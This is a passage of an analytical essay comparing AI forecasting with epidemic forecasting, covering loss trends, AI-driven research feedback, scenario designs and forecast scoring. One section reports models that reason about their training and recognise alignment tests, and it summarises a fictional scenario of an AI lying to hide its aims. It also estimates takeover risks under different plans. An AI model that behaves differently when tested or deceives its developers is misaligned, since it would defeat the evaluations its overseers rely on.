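| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ratio ranges from four to ten depending on the fitting method.

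### Whether a scaling law broke

OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law, which relates loss to computing power, implies that loss falls slightly less each year. Steady growth with unchanged methods therefore cannot make the chart's curve suddenly steepen.

Loss can fall faster if effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, grows faster. With the exponent of 0.05, a fall of 0.022 a year from a loss of about 0.9 requires effective compute to grow 1.6-fold a year, while a fall of 0.156 a year from about 0.8 requires it to grow about 77-fold. An exponent of 0.1 would reduce the 77-fold figure to about ninefold, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the size of the change. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which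 would be a much more direct test of whether the law still holds.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an undramatic explanation for the steep stretch. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and began to use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the steep stretch is catching up, and the trend should flatten.

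The other main explanation is that AI systems are now doing much of the research. Both explanations can be true, but Anthropic's losses give some support to gw. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast may arise because OpenAI's losses had been nearly flat before while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different data, so nobody can compare the levels of their losses directly.

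The bend could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility. The blog's author doubts it but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method yields 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. If uncorrected, such a change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall that followed unless OpenAI changed the method again.

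The forecast depends heavily on the cause. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, and at 0.022 a year it would take more than three years. A forecaster could know the scaling law perfectly and still be wrong by years, because the law does not predict how much computing power companies will buy or how quickly researchers will improve their methods. Similarly, a forecaster in March 2020 who knew the exact chance of infection per contact would still not have known how many contacts people would have in April.

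### From loss to abilities

In an epidemic, the infection fatality rate turns projected infections into deaths. AI forecasting has no comparable number for turning loss into abilities.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect RL at all.

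In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss dropped sharply, but METR saw no corresponding break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers tentatively suggest an explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a longer output. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

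By Northcott's criterion, a forecaster can extend the relation between computing power and loss to larger models with some confidence. The relation between loss and abilities is harder to extend, because it changed when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily. Pachocki's expectation of what models will be able to do at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore much less secure than a forecast that OpenAI will reach those losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

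### Who reacts, and in which direction

Investors, AI companies, legislators and courts react to AI forecasts much as the public and governments reacted to epidemic forecasts, but their reactions may speed up the predicted development as well as slow it. A projection of 500,000 deaths gave nobody a reason to infect more people, whereas a forecast that AI will soon do most office work could worry a labour minister and attract investors. In the response function β0/(1 + α·f + κ·p), κ was positive for nearly everyone who reacted to an epidemic forecast. Its counterpart in AI would be positive for some readers and negative for others, so even the sign of the total is uncertain.

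When Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, its listing document included a statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is part of a safety policy, so the statement was a warning. The listing was still a "blockbuster", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The warning clearly did not frighten investors off, but they had many other reasons to buy, so the listing's success does not prove that the warning attracted money.

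Companies also responded with proposals for restraint. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its losses because they would help competitors, but published them to support "future pacing efforts". As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to go beyond a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards. Kaplan replied within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's losses.

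His reply also explains how a limit could be self-defeating. Companies that had reached the limit would have a reason to seek gains from RL, which loss does not measure, and could use the wait to find better training methods. The link between loss and abilities would then change because someone had relied on it, as the Lucas critique predicts.

Anthropic's threshold resembles IHME's rule that states impose restrictions at 8 deaths per million per day, but it is harder to apply because informed people can disagree for months about whether it has been met, whereas anyone can see a state's death rate. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities are advancing at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports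 METR's estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for METR's broader estimate as about 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up, but much of its evidence is redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

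### Feedback that speeds progress up

AI progress can reinforce itself without any reaction from the public. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which leads to better training methods and then to more capable models.

Cotra estimates how much AI must already have multiplied research labour. If capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before while computing power grows at its old rate, training methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so this speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Since good ideas get harder to find, she suggests that the current figure is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold in informal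 reports.

Davidson takes the doubled pace as evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not stop such a loop at the start, but he still thinks it could do so later.

Feedback that speeds up a process makes forecasting errors more serious. Suppose an index of AI capability initially gains 10 points a year. Once it has gained x points, its annual pace is 10/(1 + 0.02·x) under restraining feedback, the same form as the response function for deaths, and 10·(1 + 0.02·x) under reinforcing feedback.

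| Invented example | Points gained in five years | If the feedback is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 50 | 50 |
| Restraining feedback | 37 | 31 |
| Reinforcing feedback | 86 | 160 |

A forecaster who assumes restraining feedback is half as strong as it really is expects 37 points instead of 31. With reinforcing feedback, the same mistake gives 86 instead of 160. Epidemic forecasters often misjudged how strongly people would react, but people became more cautious as deaths rose, which limited how far the epidemic could depart from their forecasts.

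Whether the loop is already this strong is in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread of notes, compares the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in an entry added after METR's study of Anthropic appeared. OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train heavily with RL. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled only once, so the blogger asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was the same one-time gain from RL, a year later.

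METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its conclusion deserves some weight even though outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's future progress will also help distinguish the two accounts. If it continues in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after its speed-up, that will favour a one-time gain. If it keeps getting steeper, that will favour a loop.

### What forecasters can count, and how late

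During the pandemic, the daily death count was incomplete and late, but it measured the harm people feared, and people reacted within weeks. AI may provide no such signal, because a system could become capable of serious harm before it has caused any that the public notices. People would then have to react to evidence about the system's abilities.

That evidence is getting worse in one respect, because model abilities are becoming "harder to measure", as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to Newsroom America's account of the update, models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design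 new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend in coding may not hold for choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar limit. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, a machine-learning benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

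The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that AI benchmarks depend partly on the models they test, so two indices may show the same acceleration because they share a measurement flaw. COVID-19 case counts had a comparable weakness, since they rose when more people took tests, but epidemiologists could check them against deaths and antibody surveys.

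Delay could matter more for AI than it did in the epidemic. In the earlier calculation, infections grew 14-fold in the 18 days between infection and death, which was enough to produce sharp waves. *METR Time Horizons* reports that recent models' time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, time horizons grow more than 100-fold in that time at that rate. Time horizons don't measure danger, and companies can act faster than legislatures, so this shows only that a law could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect.

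Epidemic modellers also had repeated chances to learn, because by the second wave they had data on how people had reacted to the first. AI has not yet gone through a similar cycle, in which something rises, people become alarmed enough to force it down, and it rises again. The two companies' accelerations are the closest thing to a second wave, but two cases are too few even to establish what caused them.

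### Systems that reason about their observers

Viruses adapt to the people they infect because variants that escape immunity leave more copies. Unlike a virus, a language model can represent the people who train and test it, and can act on what it infers about them. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model occasionally reasoned about how its actions during training would shape future models.

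Recent models are also increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a weaker guide to how it will behave in use. In Northcott's terms, the relation between test and use becomes unstable. People who answered contact surveys during lockdown may also have left out forbidden visitors, but researchers could compare their answers with phone data and the course of the epidemic.

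The evidence does not justify assuming that AI systems distort every measurement of them. A model that occasionally reasons about its training has not necessarily deceived its testers, and pretraining loss is hard to fake because developers compute it directly from the model's predictions. Distortion is the greatest problem for forecasts of how a system will behave when it has something to gain.

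Forecasts about AI might affect their own accuracy by influencing the systems they describe, because developers train language models on public text that includes predictions about language models. Forecasts cannot influence a virus in this way. The strength of any such effect on AI is unknown.

### Which is easier to forecast

The best argument that AI is more predictable than an epidemic is that its inputs can be estimated further ahead. Companies take years to plan and build large data centres, so a forecaster can estimate much of the computing power of the next year or two from projects already under way. Epidemic forecasters could use existing infections to estimate deaths only two or three weeks ahead. AI researchers can then use scaling laws to estimate the loss that models trained with this computing power will reach, and Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a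 model will be after pretraining.

Trends in AI have also continued in the same direction. Extrapolation failed in the pandemic because people acted to stop rising deaths, and no reaction of similar strength has yet stopped AI progress. The measured pace of that progress also seems to depend little on statistical choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

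A well-measured trend can still change. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which implies an 11-fold increase over two years. The more recent rate implies an increase of about 116-fold. METR said from the start that the trend might be faster, but it had only six data points to suggest this. Anyone who relied on the seven-month doubling time predicted far too little growth, whereas forecasters who extended a rising epidemic curve usually overpredicted.

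AI may be less predictable than an epidemic because a few companies make most of the decisions, so their mistakes and discoveries do not average out as the choices of millions of households do. This argument does not require AI's trends to be noisy. If gw is right, OpenAI's trouble with pretraining kept its curve nearly flat for two years, and solving it produced the steepest fall on record. Nobody outside the company could have estimated from earlier data when it would solve the problem.

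The size of an epidemic also has an upper limit. With an R0 of 2.4, the final-size equation limits infections to 88% of the population however badly people behave, and a forecaster who knows the fatality rate can then calculate the maximum number of deaths. Nobody has a comparable equation for what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasts of computing power and model loss a year ahead may well be better than ten-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were, but forecasts of AI abilities, and of how people will respond to them, rely on relationships that have already changed at least once.

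## How AI forecasts can be made conditional and scored

AI forecasters also have to decide how to account for people's reactions to AI. Governments and companies may slow AI down because it alarms them, perhaps after reading a forecast. Most prominent forecasts of 2025 and 2026 handle this with some kind of condition, but few make clear what would meet it.

### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

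On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

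They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the estimate of 1.7 is right, the model's forecast scores above 0.92, far worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed forecast of 50%.

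To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, much as the European COVID-19 hub gave more weight to simulations that fitted new data. The median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Filtering is risky when so few histories match, because the new date comes from simulated histories that the modellers had thought unlikely, and they have not worked out why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The dates agree fairly closely, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company.

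Lifland and colleagues hope that their condition will fail. In the same post, they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, and a slowdown that the post helped to bring about would leave the forecast untested. The condition also needs a threshold for what counts as "substantial". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 30 November for pacing AI development but called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. If companies instead agree to delay a few large training runs by three months, people will disagree about whether that slowdown was substantial.

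Forecasting what will actually happen in 2027 also requires the probability of a slowdown. If the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 65% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15%, or 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat under 50%, but he treats collective action as something that would lengthen his timelines further. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project therefore seems to be about the technology rather than politics.

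### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the project's best-known work, describes two responses instead of assuming one. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its real aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry. In one ending, OpenBrain then goes back to a less capable model. In the other, it races on, with China a few months behind.

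The endings of *AI 2027* differ in more than one decision, unlike two runs of an epidemic model that vary only vaccination. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, objects that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If so, the endings differ because of good luck as well as the slowdown.

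The endings have no probabilities, so nobody can score the choice between them. But the story makes many dated predictions before the split, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

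The grade depends on choices made afterwards. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, while averaging over categories of prediction gives roughly 58–66%. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. A scenario also gives single values without intervals, so the scorer can measure the size of a miss but cannot tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

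By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred on some benchmarks, but it had underestimated this contribution, which is the feedback that drives its plot. These comparisons do not test what a slowdown would achieve.

### Official scenarios and odds for each plan

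Governments have mostly avoided giving probabilities in their AI forecasts. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets out four plausible scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, so they are possible outcomes rather than projections under different policies. The claim that a scenario is plausible can't be scored, because it is consistent with the scenario happening or not happening.

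*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, builds five scenarios from six uncertainties. It describes them as tools for testing policies, "not predictions", and adds that the future may mix elements of all five. This suits a department checking whether a policy would work in very different futures, but it also means that no outcome could show the set to be wrong. Five scenarios are also too few to isolate the effect of each uncertainty, since even changing one at a time would take seven scenarios, a baseline and one for each uncertainty.

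*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a smaller design. It organises its scenarios by whether automated research speeds up progress quickly or gradually, and by whether development is centralised. The think tank chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought, which is a reason not to treat them as equally likely.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project gave probabilities for policies. Its *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". An accompanying document compares this plan with others that the US might attempt from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the probabilities. The first column of numbers shows the range across five of the project's authors, and the second shows Lifland's median.

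| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the US attempts it |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: leading company gives up part of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% |

This table is closer to what a minister needs than any of the official sets, because it separates how likely a policy is from what it would achieve. The estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland says. For plan D alone, the authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10% to 55%, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between plans A and D in the table.

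The estimates also depend on how people define a plan. A summary of Greenblatt (2025) gives a 7% risk of takeover under an earlier plan A, which involved ten years of international cooperation. Ryan Greenblatt was also one of five people who gave estimates for *AI 2040*, and none of them put the risk under plan A below 19%. Either he became more pessimistic or he was judging a different plan. At most one of these plans will happen, so the takeover column can never be scored as a whole.

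### Conditional questions

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let people make forecasts that depend on a stated condition. For example, forecasters might answer two questions, one on the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if Congress passes a licensing law by 2028, and one on the chance if it does not. Once it is clear whether the law has passed in time, the platform cancels the question whose condition was not met and later scores the other. On a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, traders get their stakes back if the condition is not met.

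Conditional questions make the condition explicit and require forecasters to give a number for each branch. They work less well for unlikely policies, which may be the ones officials most need to understand. If a treaty has a 3% chance of being adopted, forecasters have little reason to work on the question that assumes its adoption, because they know the platform will almost certainly cancel it.

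### Harm given a law is not the effect of the law

Conditional questions have a worse problem, which remains even if every forecaster is well informed and honest. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, dangerous ones where AI is hard to control and safe ones where it is not. Legislators see some of the evidence, so they pass a law in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. The law halves the risk of serious harm in both.

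| | Law passes | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is dangerous | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of harm in a dangerous world | 20% | 40% |
| Risk of harm in a safe world | 2% | 4% |
| Overall risk of harm | 16.4% | 11.2% |

With the law, the overall risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. Without it, the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. These are the correct answers to the two conditional questions, and a forecaster who gave any others would expect a worse score. Yet a government that used them to choose a policy would reject a law that halves the risk. The risk would be 11% if the law passed in every world and 22% if it passed in none.

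The numbers make the law look worse than it is because governments are more likely to pass it when the danger is high. Studies of lockdowns had the same problem, since governments imposed them where people were already dying. But if only careful governments pass the law, and they have fewer accidents anyway, the law will look better than it is.

One remedy is to condition the forecast on what the legislators knew, as well as on whether they pass the law. Suppose they rely on a public safety test that gives a warning in 90% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones, and they pass the law 87.5% of the time after a warning and 12.5% of the time otherwise. The law then passes in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones, as before. After a warning, the risk is 18.2% with the law and 36.4% without it. Without a warning, it is 3.8% with the law and 7.6% without it. Both comparisons correctly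 show that the law halves the risk, even though the test is sometimes wrong. But if legislators also act on secret briefings, part of the bias returns.

Deciding by lottery whether the law passes would remove the bias altogether, because its passing would then not be evidence of danger. The answers to the two questions would be 11% and 22%. No legislature is likely to do this with a major law, but a regulator could use a lottery to decide which companies face an extra inspection first.

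Forecasters can instead estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy from a given starting point, as Lifland did when he assumed that each plan begins in early 2029. These are the right estimates for choosing a plan, but they are harder to score because nobody can observe how the same world would have turned out under another plan.

### A two-by-two for AI

AI forecasting could adapt the epidemic hubs' method, in which several teams model the same few scenarios. A hypothetical round could cover the year from 1 July 2027.

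The decision is how tightly the US limits AI training. Under strict limits, companies may not start a training run that uses more computing power than the largest run completed before July, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Under loose limits, they only have to report their runs. The organisers will count a compromise as strict if it caps runs at no more than twice the largest earlier run, and will count any weaker rule as loose.

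The uncertainty is how far AI research has been automated. From April to June 2027, before the limits start, an outside auditor measures the share of research tasks at the leading company that AI completes with only human review. The scenarios set this share at 30% or 70%, and the organisers later use whichever is closer to the auditor's result. If they used the 2028 level instead, strict limits might already have reduced it, and comparing strict with loose limits at the same level of automation would hide part of the limits' effect.

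Each team projects several outcomes before July. One is how many points the best model that evaluators can test will gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another, more directly related to harm, is whether companies will report any incident in which an AI system escaped its operator's control for more than a day. The table gives one team's projected gain on the index, with an 80% interval.

| | 30% of research automated | 70% of research automated |
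|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 8 (4–14) | 14 (6–26) |
| Loose limits | 15 (9–24) | 35 (16–70) |

In this team's model, strict limits prevent 7 points of progress if automation is low and 21 if it is high. An official who doubts that the limits are worth imposing can see that this depends on the auditor's result.

The organisers also have to say in advance what would void a scenario. If a court suspends the limits in January 2028, the strict scenarios stop counting from then on. A war that halves the supply of AI chips voids all four scenarios. Scenarios still count if companies secretly break the limits, because teams have to predict evasion as part of the response. If evasion did void a scenario, a team could excuse any wrong forecast by saying that people had not complied.

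If Congress passes no limits, the auditor finds 65% automation, and the index rises by 50 points, only the projection for loose limits and 70% automation is scored. Its weighted interval score, calculated from the median and the single interval, is (7.5 + 5.4)/1.5, or 8.6. A simple forecast that last year's gain of 15 points will repeat, with an interval of 9 to 21, scores 31.8, so the team did much better. The organisers would use the Brier score for the yes-or-no question about incidents.

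The good score does not confirm the 21 points, because nobody observed the year with strict limits. Researchers could compare neighbouring counties to study stay-at-home orders, but AI offers fewer such comparisons because a model trained in one country is soon used in many. The teams should also give a probability for each level of automation so readers can weigh the columns. An official choosing between the rows does not need a probability for strict limits, because whether to impose them is partly the official's own decision.

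### Surprises, rare events and vivid stories

Such a design can omit whatever turns out to matter most. Unforeseen variants interrupted half of the American COVID-19 scenario rounds, and a new training method that needs little computing power could similarly interrupt a round about limits on computing power. Adding a third factor would cover only a surprise that somebody has foreseen. Short rounds help more, because teams can start again with new assumptions every few months. The organisers should also avoid voiding a round whenever progress is surprising. If the teams were supposed to predict progress under a cap, failing to anticipate such a training method is an error in their projection.

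Another objection is that few AI outcomes happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated accidents, and the true chance is 20%. There is about a one in five chance that two or fewer will happen, in which case her record won't show that she underestimated the risk. The problem is worse for a global catastrophe, because there is no series of cases to score.

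Forecasters can score intermediate predictions before the final outcome is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined Anthropic's loosely worded prediction of powerful AI precisely enough to be proved wrong, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. Redwood Research also wished that Anthropic had predicted earlier developments, so that people could judge a forecast for 2027 in 2026.

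Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is useful evidence that a good record in one field may not carry over to another. But the results are closer to one test than to dozens, because if progress happens to be fast for 18 months, everyone who expected fast progress looks good on all the questions. The results also provide little evidence about who can predict the effect of a law.

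A different risk is that readers take one vivid scenario as the expected future. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did intend it as a forecast, but in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published. Their median dates were later, so they had thought such AI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

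Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. Lifland acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, but argues that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even when it is unlikely. *AI 2040* applies the same idea to policy, arguing that most AI policy proposals no longer seem workable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

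That is a good reason to write the stories, but the probabilities should appear beside them. The main story of *AI 2040* follows a plan that its authors give a 3–15% chance, and the race they consider most likely is one of the alternatives. Readers of Report 9 overlooked a condition stated in words, and a label such as "not a prediction" is just as easy to miss. In the two-by-two, organisers could publish a short story for each of the four scenarios on one page, with the chance of each level of automation in the heading.
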